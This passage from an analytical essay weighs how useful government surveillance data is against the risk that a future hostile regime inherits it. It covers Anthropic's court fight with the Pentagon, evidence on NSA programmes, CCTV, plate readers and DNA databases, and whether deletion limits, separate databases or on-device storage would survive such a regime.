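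- In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports. On 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one.

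Judge Katsas, who had dissented in the SAVE case, wrote the majority opinion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, he found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, where Katsas had worried that the model the Pentagon would need in three months would be totally different from the one it was using.

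On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Neither court has decided whether the surveillance that Amodei described would be legal, because both cases concern the government's treatment of a supplier.

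### Should companies or elected governments set the limits?

Many people who dislike the Pentagon's tactics still think a company should not decide what a government may do. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made this case in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the argument that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk, even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage anything.

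The democratic point also applies outside war. Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. A different executive might refuse to let the police use AI to find kidnapped children, or might drop every limit for a large enough contract, and voters could not remove that executive either. Anthropic partly accepts this point, since Amodei concedes in his statement that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions.

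One reply is that a refusal to sell is not a veto, because the Pentagon could and did buy from someone else. Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, notes that the contract opportunity went to OpenAI. This answers the worry about democracy, but it also shows how little one company's refusal protects people. If a phone company refuses to connect a tap, officials cannot easily move everyone's calls to another network. Anthropic's limit, by contrast, depended on its customer's honesty, and the customer could replace Anthropic within days.

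The other reply is that Congress has never voted on much of what "all lawful uses" permits, though the phrase sounds like a limit set by voters. Congress wrote the main surveillance statutes before a model could read a purchased database and describe every person in it. EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, says the job of protecting privacy has fallen to large technology companies, "something no one wants, including Big Tech". It thinks companies must be free to set their own limits until Congress acts. Senator Mark Warner concluded that Congress should write binding rules on AI for national security.

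That conclusion seems right, and it doesn't conflict with the institute's argument, because Congress is elected too. But until Congress acts, the officials a rule would restrain also decide what "lawful" covers. A law passed by Congress would still be a rule about use, so premise 3 applies to it as well.

### What a regime could infer without the records

AI increases the harm a future regime could do with inherited records, which strengthens the case for deleting them. It also weakens that case, because the regime may be able to infer the deleted information from other data. EFF gives the example of an agency that wants to know who attends a particular mosque. Even if no official had ever recorded anyone's religion, the agency could combine data on visits to the mosque's website, accounts that follow it on social media, and phones that were nearby at prayer times.

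Researchers could infer private traits from ordinary online data before language models existed. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and his colleagues studied the Facebook likes of 58,000 volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their statistical model could tell which was which 85 percent of the time. Ten years later, a team in Zurich led by Robin Staab asked GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models, to guess facts such as age, city and income from people's Reddit comments. Its first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators.

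A city that deletes its plate scans leaves public posts and shopping records in place, and a law on government databases would mostly not cover them. A modern regime could use data that companies hold or people have published to make a rough list of Jews or gay men, without a registration order or old police files. The list would contain many errors, but a government willing to persecute people may not care.

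A model can guess that someone holds the views of a protester, but it can't tell whether that person went to a particular march unless a camera, a phone or another person recorded it. If someone parked two streets away and went home early, plate scans may be the only trace of their visit. Deleting the scans then matters more than it used to, but it hardly matters if the person's phone was switched on and left a record too.

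## What surveillance data is good for

Deleting surveillance data means losing whatever good it did that nothing else would have done. Premise 5 of the case for restricting now is that this loss is worth accepting. Agencies usually publish other figures, such as how many searches their staff ran or how many investigations the data "contributed" to. If detectives look up a thief's number plate and then identify him by a fingerprint, the lookup still adds to those figures, although they would have identified him without it.

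Researchers can test street cameras by comparing streets that got them with similar streets that did not. Nobody outside the government can run that kind of test on a secret programme, so the evidence on secret programmes comes mainly from reviewers allowed to read the files.

### Bulk telephone records

The most thorough review of this kind covers the first programme that Snowden exposed. From late 2001 the NSA gathered nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies, at first on the president's authority and from 2006 under secret court orders. The records did not include what people said, and the agency kept them for five years.

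Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. If each phone had contact with 40 others, one search could reach 64,000 numbers at the third step.

After the leak, intelligence officials listed 54 successes from NSA surveillance, 12 of which involved the phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), which had access to classified files, examined all 12. In five cases the records reassured investigators that a foreign plot had no American connection. In seven they added or confirmed details about people the government already knew, and in one they arguably helped to identify a new suspect. The board found no case in which they led directly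 to the discovery or disruption of a plot, and concluded that the programme had shown "minimal value" against terrorism.

The best-known of the 12 was Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA discovered it by reading emails in which Zazi asked an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan how to mix explosives. The phone records supplied a number for one accomplice, but the FBI already knew about him and did not arrest him until months after the plot collapsed.

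The one new suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that an unfamiliar San Diego number was indirectly linked to a Somali number used by the militant group al-Shabaab. The number was Moalin's, and the FBI, which had closed an earlier investigation of him, opened a new one. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three others of sending money to al-Shabaab. The board called the tip the catalyst for the new investigation, but added that the FBI might well have noticed Moalin's number anyway, because it was already linked to other open investigations.

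FBI deputy director Sean Joyce had told Congress that the bureau could not have reopened the case without the tip. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the bulk collection had broken the law, but upheld the convictions because the government had not needed the phone records to get the wiretap that produced its main evidence. The judges wrote that the classified record did not support any different impression officials had given the public. A tip can restart an investigation without supplying any of the evidence, so the board and the court may both be right. Even so, the programme's best case was modest, involving $10,900 and no planned attack.

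Supporters also argued that the programme could have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001. Early in 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls without knowing where they came from. The board answered that the agency knew the safe house's number and could have asked phone companies for records for that number alone. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but didn't tell the FBI.

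Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns. The board replied that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot or of the failed bombings of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and Times Square in 2010. That is fair, but major attacks are so rare that a few years of failure can't rule out a later success. Two of the board's five members voted against its recommendation to end the programme.

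After Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, phone companies kept the records and the NSA could request only those within two steps of a suspect's number. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail* (Setzer, 2020) reports that this narrower program led to only one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. Only two of its 15 intelligence reports gave the FBI information it did not already have. The program had cost about $100 million by the time the NSA suspended it in early 2019 over compliance problems.

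### Section 702

The case for Section 702, which the NSA used to target about 350,000 foreigners abroad in 2025, is much stronger. In a separate report in July 2014, the same board found about 30 cases in which this surveillance first revealed unknown terrorists or plots. It also produced the emails that exposed Zazi. In 2023 a majority of the board concluded that the programme made the country safer but, as Lawfare reports, also found that it had intruded on the privacy of Americans and foreigners.

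According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 used information from the programme. The programme also helped foreign police arrest people planning an attack on a concert in Europe and let the FBI warn a transport hub about Chinese hackers.

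These figures show how heavily the agencies rely on Section 702, but not how much they would have learned without it. The agencies also supplied most of the examples. By 2026 the board had only one member, and its staff issued the report without a vote. After FBI searches for Americans' information fell by 87 percent in two years, the staff warned that agents might be missing threats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that this emphasis is unusual for a board that has mostly worried about misuse.

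The evidence that those searches are useful is weaker than the evidence for the programme as a whole. The Brennan Center quotes the board's 2023 finding that the FBI struggled to give examples of the searches' unique value in criminal investigations. But the 2026 report describes a man in the United States who had chosen infrastructure to attack. The FBI stopped him less than a month after first identifying him, and says that searches of Section 702 data helped it follow his plans.

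In 2014 the board also unanimously judged the programme "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because the NSA may not target anyone in the United States. That judgement holds only as long as the government obeys the rule. But if the two programmes are typical, limiting surveillance to chosen targets sacrifices little security, since the programme that collected everyone's records achieved far less than the one that started from particular people.

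### Street cameras

Researchers have studied street cameras far more than any other kind of surveillance. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations, most of them British or American. Each counted crimes before and after cameras were installed, both in the area with cameras and in a comparison area without them. The average result was equivalent to crime falling from 100 offences to 88 in the area with cameras while staying at 100 in the comparison area. That is a ratio of 1.14 (100 divided by 88), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.22.

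The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, has updated its 2015 guide *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* with these findings. The guide breaks down the average.

| Crime or place | Number of studies | Change in crime with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | 76 | 13% lower |
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% lower |
| Town and city centres | 33 | no significant change |
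| Drug crime | 6 | 20% lower |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% lower |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% lower |
| Violent crime | 29 | no significant change |

The College rates this evidence as strong, but Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, rated the same review "low" on a standard checklist, partly because it had not assessed each study's risk of bias. The results also varied so much between places that the average is a poor guide to a camera's effect on any particular street. Gaffney and colleagues found that the schemes returned little for their cost on average, partly because one of their largest effects was on car theft, which does comparatively little financial harm.

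In studies, cameras reduced crime by about 15 percent where staff watched the footage live, but had no detectable effect where they only recorded. The recordings, however, are the part that would be valuable to a future government. Deleting old footage would therefore give up little of the measured crime prevention, though it could make crimes harder to solve.

The best evidence that footage helps detectives comes from the criminologist Matthew Ashby's study of 251,195 crimes recorded on British railways between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had footage in 45 percent of cases and judged it useful in 29 percent of all cases. For almost every type of crime, police solved a larger share of cases when they had useful footage. But the cases with useful footage may have been easier to solve for other reasons, and railway stations have more cameras than most streets.

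American studies that used comparison groups found less:

- In Dallas, Wheeler, in *CCTV and clearance rates paper published*, describes his study with Yeondae Jung of 329 police cameras and more than 15,000 nearby thefts. They estimated that the cameras helped to solve fewer than 300 extra thefts, and had little effect on other crimes.
- In Milwaukee, police made arrests at a 14 percent higher rate at junctions with new cameras than at similar ones without, according to CrimeSolutions' *Milwaukee's (Wis.) Closed-Circuit Television Camera Program*, a Justice Department summary. *How do closed circuit television cameras impact crimes and clearances* evaluates the same city's cameras and calls the evidence on solving crimes limited.
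- In Chicago, *The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology and video surveillance* (2025) compared shootings near cameras and gunshot sensors with similar shootings elsewhere. Neither technology made police more likely to solve them.

### Plate readers and facial recognition

There is much less independent evidence on number-plate readers. In 2011 Cynthia Lum and her colleagues at George Mason University published an experiment in which they randomly chose which crime hot spots in two neighbouring Virginia jurisdictions would get patrol cars with readers. They found no reduction in car theft or crime generally, but the trial was short and used few devices, so it could have missed a modest effect. In 2019 Christopher Koper and Lum studied a much larger network and found signs that it had helped police solve car thefts and robberies.

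Neither study measured how much a city would lose by deleting its scans sooner. The plate readers in the Virginia experiment mainly checked passing cars against a hot list, which requires no archive. Detectives need an archive to trace a car they learn about later. In December 2025 police used plate cameras to track the car of the man suspected of shooting students at Brown University and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many people might think a case that serious justifies a whole network. But the useful scans were only days old, so keeping scans for a fairly short time would have been enough.

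Figures from the companies that sell surveillance systems are a poor substitute for independent studies. Schneier and Cohn complain that Flock Safety's data count a police match in its database as a solved crime.

Most independent tests of facial recognition measure its accuracy. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the system that London's police use to scan crowds. At the recommended setting, it spotted 89 percent of the people on a watch list who walked past. With 10,000 names on the list, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. At that rate, a street with 60,000 passers-by a day would produce about ten false alerts a day.

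In 2024, Thaddeus Johnson and his colleagues compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020 and reported that violent crime and homicide fell where police adopted facial recognition. Cities that buy such software may also be changing their policing in other ways, which may explain part of the decline. In 2022, Johnson and another group of colleagues found wider racial gaps in arrests among police forces that used the technology.

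### DNA databases

Police DNA databases have the most convincing evidence of any tool described so far. American states began taking DNA from different groups of offenders on different dates. *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (2017), by the economist Jennifer Doleac, compares people released shortly before a state's start date with otherwise similar people released shortly after it. Being in the database made serious violent offenders 17 percent less likely to be convicted again within five years, and serious property offenders 6 percent less likely.

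Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Doleac and Rasmus Landersø found a larger effect in Denmark. In 2005 the Danish police started taking DNA from anyone they charged with a crime punishable by at least 18 months in prison, and the share of charged people who were in the database rose from about 4 percent to about 40 percent. Being added to the database cut reoffending in the following year by up to 42 percent. It also made people more likely to find work or enrol in education.

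A DNA profile makes reoffenders easier to catch, which by itself would raise recorded reoffending. Recorded reoffending fell anyway, so the deterrent effect must have been strong. But the studies are weak evidence for registering a whole population, because they cover people already charged or convicted, and most people would never commit the crimes that a database deters.

A DNA profile also helps to identify the person's relatives, and people can't change their DNA if the government changes. But a regime can collect DNA itself. Around 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang collected it from millions of residents, partly through a free health-check programme. Deleting a democracy's criminal DNA database would give up a large, well-measured benefit, and would delay a regime with that much control by perhaps a year or two.

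### Censuses, tax files and disease registers

A census collects data on a whole population, including people suspected of nothing, though people rarely think of it as surveillance. In 2011 Canada's Conservative government replaced the compulsory long census form with a voluntary survey, arguing that the state should not force people to answer intrusive questions. The response rate fell from 94 percent to 69 percent. Statistics Canada judged the results for about a quarter of the country's municipalities, most of them small, too unreliable to publish. The next government restored the compulsory form for 2016, and almost 98 percent of households answered.

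Governments use population counts to distribute money. The US Census Bureau found that its data guided the distribution of about $2.8 trillion through 353 federal programmes in 2021. Towns that the census undercounts may get less than their share for schools and hospitals. Officials do not need to keep people's names after the count for this purpose, but even data without names can be used to harm people. The internment of Japanese Americans relied partly on counts of city blocks without names.

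Tax files do require names. In a Danish experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and his colleagues worked with the tax authority, which audited a randomly chosen half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. People evaded almost nothing on income that employers or banks had reported to the authority, but left out about 40 percent of the income they were left to report themselves. A state without these records would have to raise other taxes or cut pensions and benefits, and would often not know who was entitled to them.

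Researchers can use disease registers to detect harms that no single doctor could notice, and to rule out suspected ones. To test whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, Danish researchers used national identity numbers to link vaccination records to diagnoses. Their 2019 study covered 657,461 children and found no increase in risk. A study that asked parents to volunteer would have been smaller, and worried parents might have been more likely to join.

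Some health benefits of surveillance data don't require a central archive. In late 2020, the Covid app in England and Wales warned people who had been near an infected user. It stored each phone's encounters on the phone itself and deleted them after two weeks. Chris Wymant and his colleagues estimated in *Nature* that the app prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections in three months, depending on the method. The range is wide because they had to estimate how the epidemic would have gone without the app.

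Restricting surveillance data cannot mean restricting all personal data. A government that deleted its tax files and health records to protect its citizens from a future tyrant would leave many of them poorer and sicker now. But these records are also among the most dangerous that a hostile government could inherit. A list of HIV patients, for example, could be as harmful as the old police lists of gay men.

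Limits on how governments use personal data can protect its benefits as well as the people it describes. Registers depend on truthful answers, and many people will stop giving them if they expect the police to read them. In January 2021 Singapore's government admitted that police could obtain data from its contact-tracing system, although a minister had said the data would be used only to trace infections. Parliament soon restricted police use to serious crimes. In the United States, Yale's Budget Lab estimated that sharing tax records with immigration officers could cost the government roughly $300 billion over ten years, because immigrants would stop filing returns or take jobs off the books.

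### Could surveillance prevent a catastrophe?

Some philosophers expect a far greater benefit from surveillance than any of these. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that it is easier to harm people than to help them, and that science is letting smaller and smaller groups do greater harm. They think liberal democracies will have to watch their citizens more closely to stop terrorists from using biological or nuclear weapons, and they deny that people have a moral right to privacy that would forbid this. Their main remedy is to improve human morality, perhaps with drugs or genetic changes, but they accept that this is a long way off.

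Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, developed the argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn beneficial balls and some mixed ones, but it may one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use one, the world would have about 8,000 such people, and threats of punishment would not stop those who were ready to die.

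Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some discovery will make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at stopping crimes before they happen and at global governance. To show how far prevention might have to go, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software checks the recordings and alerts human officers when someone seems to be building a weapon. He estimated the cost at slightly under one percent of the world's yearly output, and newer AI models would make the analysis cheaper.

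Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he does not recommend building the device now. He warns that such surveillance could help a despotic government entrench itself, and that a bad world government could be very hard to escape. He also sees a danger in building the system and leaving it switched off until a black ball appears, which he, like Binney, describes as turnkey totalitarianism. To reduce that danger, he suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use it.

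The argument that surveillance could prevent an engineered epidemic is hard to dismiss, because a single one could outweigh every benefit and harm that researchers have measured. But it does little to justify the data that democracies hold today. Preventing a home-made plague would require watching kitchens and laboratories in every country, so nearly all of the danger would remain if one state collected phone records or license plate scans.

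Watching everyone also produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 people in a country of 330 million are planning a massacre, and software recognises 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 99 plotters and about 330,000 innocent people, or more than 3,000 for each plotter. Bostrom's device would do better, because seeing someone assemble a bomb is stronger evidence than a guess about their intentions based on phone calls. Narrower controls might prevent much of the same harm at far less risk. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, can check orders for dangerous sequences without watching their customers' lives.

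Past attacks give some reason to investigate suspects more thoroughly before watching everyone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people within days. Police had found traces linked to sarin in soil near its compound the previous November and were planning a raid when the cult attacked. As with Mihdhar, the authorities had the crucial information and acted too late. Bostrom worries most about a lone attacker with no record, who might leave no such clue.

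Schneier and Cohn challenged the security argument for mass surveillance in September 2026. They wrote that the national security agencies had never published a full analysis of its costs, including the staff it takes away from other work, or shown that it stopped attacks they could not have stopped otherwise. They also found that nobody had comprehensively tested whether other methods would work as well in policing and immigration enforcement.

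Surveillance may work even when there are no public accounts of its successes, and Section 702 probably does prevent attacks. But the agencies hold both the data and the evidence of its value, so it is reasonable to ask them for proof. In 2014 the oversight board took that view of the phone records programme, saying that such an intrusion on privacy "requires a strong showing of efficacy".

A city could roughly estimate, at little expense, what it would lose by deleting license plate scans sooner. Detectives could spend a year recording how old the crucial scan was in each case that scans helped to solve, and whether they had another lead to the same suspect.

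## Kinds of restriction and which would survive a hostile government

Even after measuring how useful its old license plate scans were, a city would still have to choose how to limit them. It could forbid some searches, appoint an inspector, delete scans sooner or remove the cameras. Anyone worried about a future government should ask whether each option would still protect people after the council that chose it had left office.

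Suppose the hostile government came to power legally. It runs the ministries and the police, can pass ordinary laws, and will defy a court if it has to. It can undo any limit on future surveillance, but restrictions differ in how long they take to undo and in whether they leave it records from before it took power.

| Kind of limit | Example | What a successor must do | Legitimate use that survives |
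|---|---|---|---|
| Use limit | Singapore's contact-tracing law | Change a rule, within days | Nearly all |
| Independent oversight | US privacy board | Dismiss the members, in a day | All |
| Separate databases | German census judgment | Change a law or defy a court, then merge the files, within months | Most |
| Retention limit | New Hampshire's plate scans | Switch off deletion, then wait for new data | Live alerts and searches of recent data |
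| Data kept on phones | Covid app in England and Wales | Rebuild the system, then wait for new data | Warnings to users, but not investigations |
| No collection | Speed cameras that record only speeders | Build or convert a system, then wait for new data | Only what never needed the data |
| Emergency deletion | Paris police files in 1940 | Arrive before anyone finishes | All until the emergency, then little |

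The limits that are hardest to undo generally hinder investigators the most. Short retention periods are a partial exception, because old data is often of little use to them.

Alston and Carugati explain in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* why restrictions are easier to lose than surveillance. Data gathered while the rules are too loose outlasts any later correction, whereas a later government can undo rules that are too strict by starting to collect. So even lawmakers who err equally often in both directions end up with more surveillance over time. One of their examples is the 2015 law that ended the bulk collection of phone records but left the existing records in place. The NSA did stop analysts from searching those records, and said it was keeping them only because people suing over the programme might need them as evidence. The argument applies best to records that stay useful for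 decades, such as fingerprints, and less well to licence-plate scans, which lose much of their value as people move house and change cars.

### Promises about use

When Singapore introduced its TraceTogether app in 2020, the government promised to use the data only to contain the coronavirus, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). But the promise wasn't legally binding. The Criminal Procedure Code lets police demand data for an investigation, and nobody had exempted the app, so police could lawfully use that power in a murder case. In Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government acknowledged that it had been wrong not to tell people that the code applied.

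Parliament turned the promise into a narrower law in February 2021. South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* lists the seven categories of crime for which police could still use the data: terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, weapons, drugs and escape from custody. Officials who broke the rule risked a fine of up to S$20,000 and two years in prison. That September, home affairs minister Shanmugam (2021) reported in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question* that police had not accessed the data for investigations since February.

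The law therefore seems to have held, at least under the government that wrote it. The reporter Dewey Sim noted that ministers would have to go back to parliament to lengthen the list. That requirement is a safeguard only if parliament might refuse. Singapore's governing party held 83 of the 93 elected seats and had passed the law within a month of admitting the problem, so a hostile successor with the same majority could have widened it just as fast.

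Putting a use limit in the constitution does not necessarily make it last longer. The Weimar constitution protected the secrecy of letters, telegrams and telephone calls. On 28 February 1933, the day after the Reichstag fire, President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended this protection along with several others. The police could then use the postal service's existing powers of interception.

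Limits on how data is used still help protect against ordinary misuse, and governments lose very little by adopting them. Singapore kept tracing infections throughout, and people who trusted the new law had more reason to keep the app.

### Overseers who can be dismissed

Independent overseers protect people only while they are in office. Trump fired the three Democrats on the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. The law that set up the board gives members six-year terms but doesn't say whether the president may remove them. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May that the firings of two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, were illegal and void.

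Six weeks later, three D.C. Circuit judges suspended Walton's ruling while the government appealed (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The court then put the case aside to wait for a Supreme Court case about a fired member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues' summary, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court's decision ended such protections against removal. In November 2026, 22 months after the firings, James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* still urged the appeals court to defend the board.

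In July 2026 Trump fired two members of the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, and a third resigned. That left the commission with no members, according to Roll Call's *After Thursday night firings, election commission has no members* (2026).

People who think a president should be able to fire such officials have a democratic argument. Voters can hold a president responsible for the executive branch, but they have no way to remove a board member he cannot fire. Anyone who relies mainly on elections to prevent abuse has some reason to agree. But voters need these overseers to tell them what happens in secret programmes.

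Outside courts can rule against a dismissal but seldom reverse it in time. Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term early by abolishing his office at the start of 2012. The European Union's highest court ruled in April 2014 that this broke EU law, but by then a new authority had been in place for more than two years. Reports that an overseer publishes while in office survive a dismissal. Trump could fire the American board, but he could not withdraw what it had published in 2014 about the phone records programme.

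### Separate databases

West Germany planned a census for April 1983. Officials meant to use the answers for statistics, but the law also let town halls correct their population registers against the census forms and pass some data to other authorities. Hundreds of citizens' groups called for a boycott. The Federal Constitutional Court stopped the census two weeks before it was due to start and gave its judgment on 15 December.

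The judges derived a new right, informational self-determination, from the constitution's protection of dignity and personal freedom. Under this right, people may in principle decide who discloses and uses their personal data. The judges reasoned that no personal data was trivial any more, because computers could combine facts that were harmless separately. They also wrote that people who expect the authorities to record their attendance at a meeting may stay away, which harms democracy as well as those people.

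The court upheld most of the census but struck down the comparison with town registers and the transfers to other authorities. Officials who collect answers for statistics may not pass them to officials who could act against the people who gave them. The court also required staff to separate names from answers and to delete identifying details as early as possible. The government held a revised census in 1987, so nearly all of the legitimate use survived.

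In Germany it would be hard to openly abolish the separation of government databases. Amending the constitution takes two thirds of both houses of parliament, and the right that protects the separation rests partly on human dignity, a principle no majority may abandon. But parliament can weaken the separation in small steps. In the late 2000s Germany gave every resident a permanent tax number, which officials were to use only for tax. In 2021 parliament decided to use the same number to identify people in about fifty other registers, so that citizens would not have to give their details repeatedly. The purpose is sensible, and the law requires officials to log data exchanges, but the common number would also make it far easier for a hostile government to match the files.

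A hostile government would have to replace or defy the constitutional court before it could combine the databases. Combining them can be fast, as it was when the United States expanded its SAVE system despite the Privacy Act. Keeping databases separate gives a country time only if the agencies that hold them answer to different people, as they may in a federal system.

### Deletion deadlines

American states set very different limits on how long police may keep license plate scans. In New Hampshire, police must delete a scan within three minutes unless it leads to an arrest or matches a wanted vehicle or missing person. Maine allows 21 days, Arkansas 150 days and Georgia 30 months. Some states, including California, set no general deadline for police.

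Retention limits determine how much data a future government inherits. Alston and Carugati put Flock Safety's cameras at roughly 20 billion plate reads a month. If every customer kept its scans for two years, a new government would find about 480 billion of them. It would find 20 billion if the limit were 30 days, fewer than 5 billion if it were the seven days Flock now recommends, and about 1.4 million if it were New Hampshire's three minutes.

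A successor government could undo a deletion deadline in a week by changing the law and a software setting. It would then have to wait for new scans to accumulate, and it couldn't shorten that wait by decree. A deadline gives little protection to someone the regime starts watching on its first day, but it prevents the regime from seeing older records of what that person did.

How much police lose depends on how soon they must delete the data. A three-minute limit leaves them only live alerts. A one-month limit would have covered the Brown University search, and a six-month limit would have covered the typical search at three of the departments in the California audit. This evidence suggests that a limit of a few weeks or months keeps most of the data's usefulness to police and removes most of the archive.

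A deletion deadline works only if someone checks that the data is deleted and that no other agency kept a copy. In 2012 the NSA found that one of its servers held more than 3,000 files of phone records older than the five-year limit. Nobody seems to have kept them deliberately. A city that shares its scans with a thousand agencies, as Sacramento did, needs a limit that also applies to those agencies.

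### Data that stays on people's phones

Singapore's app and the one in England and Wales both recorded encounters on users' phones. They differed in who could read the records:

- In Singapore, the health ministry issued each phone a series of temporary codes, and phones exchanged these codes by Bluetooth when they came close. Only the ministry had the key that linked the codes to people. If an infected user uploaded the stored codes, officials could work out whom that person had met.
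- In England and Wales, phones generated their own random codes. An infected user could agree to publish the codes that their own phone had sent out. Every other phone then downloaded the published list and checked it against what it had received. Officials never learned who had met whom.

A minister who wanted the second system's data would have to replace the app, persuade people to install the new version, and wait for new encounters. Apple and Google might also have to cooperate. The British government had begun with a central design, which it tested on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. It abandoned that design in June, partly because the app detected only about 4 percent of nearby iPhones and Apple offered better Bluetooth access only to apps that kept the matching on the phone. Sanchez's point that architecture can require someone else's cooperation applied even to an elected government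 in a pandemic.

This meant that health officials could not map the spread of infection from person to person or phone the people at risk, and police could not have used the records to solve a murder. The app still prevented a large number of infections.

Google made a similar change for its own users, for commercial reasons. Police had been serving it with geofence warrants, which order a company to identify every phone in a given area at a given time. According to Alston and Carugati, the number of these warrants grew from a handful in 2016 to more than 11,000 in 2020. Starting in 2023, Google moved its users' location history onto their phones, so it no longer had a central file to search. The privacy website I Am Not the Product notes that Microsoft, Yahoo, Uber and Snap still keep location data on their own servers.

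The cypherpunks, activists who have promoted strong encryption since the 1990s, argue that citizens should rely on it because it often still works when officials ignore the law. *How to Preserve Privacy in the Age of Mass Surveillance*, a Blog of the APA post by the philosopher Patrick Anderson, contrasts their view with the political view that democracies must regulate surveillance. Anderson thinks the political view is unrealistic because Congress has so often failed to restrain surveillance, though he would still pursue legal protection where possible.

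Encryption would survive a hostile government better than any use limit, because a government that inherits encrypted messages without the keys can learn very little from them. But encryption protects messages only while the method remains secure, and a government can store them in the hope of reading them later. It can also seize an unlocked phone, or infect one with spyware, as Poland's government did. It can pressure companies too, as the British government did in early 2025 when it secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users.

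Encryption that hides a citizen's data from a future tyrant also hides it from today's police, even when they have a warrant and a good reason. Other citizens might reasonably want a say in its use.

### Not collecting

The Massachusetts branch of the ACLU opposes unregulated plate readers but accepts speed cameras under proper rules. In *We're privacy hawks. Here's why we're alarmed by license plate readers*, Sheridan (2026) explains that plate readers record every driver, whereas speed cameras record only cars that break a specific traffic rule. A government that inherited the speed cameras' files would have a list of speeding tickets. Recording only violators hardly affects a city's ability to catch speeders.

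However, the cameras would remain. If a new government could reprogram them to photograph everyone, it would have a plate-reading network within weeks, though it would have to wait for scans to accumulate. Schwartz and Alajaji (2026), in *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance*, object to the network itself, calling it an "inherently dangerous infrastructure". Taking the cameras down would force a successor to buy and install them again, which would take months or a few years. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, built its national network in less than a decade without emergency powers.

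Governments also decline to ask certain questions. Since 1976 American law has forbidden the Census Bureau to compel anyone to disclose their religious beliefs. This gives little protection when a regime can order people to answer, as France's similar restraint showed in 1940. Not asking best protects facts that nobody would volunteer, such as who attended a march.

Agencies can also get around a ban if neighbouring agencies keep collecting the data. San Francisco barred its agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and its police later asked other departments to run searches for them.

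### Emergency deletion

Attempts to destroy surveillance data when danger approaches have a poor record, although in theory this would let governments keep all the data and its benefits until the last moment.

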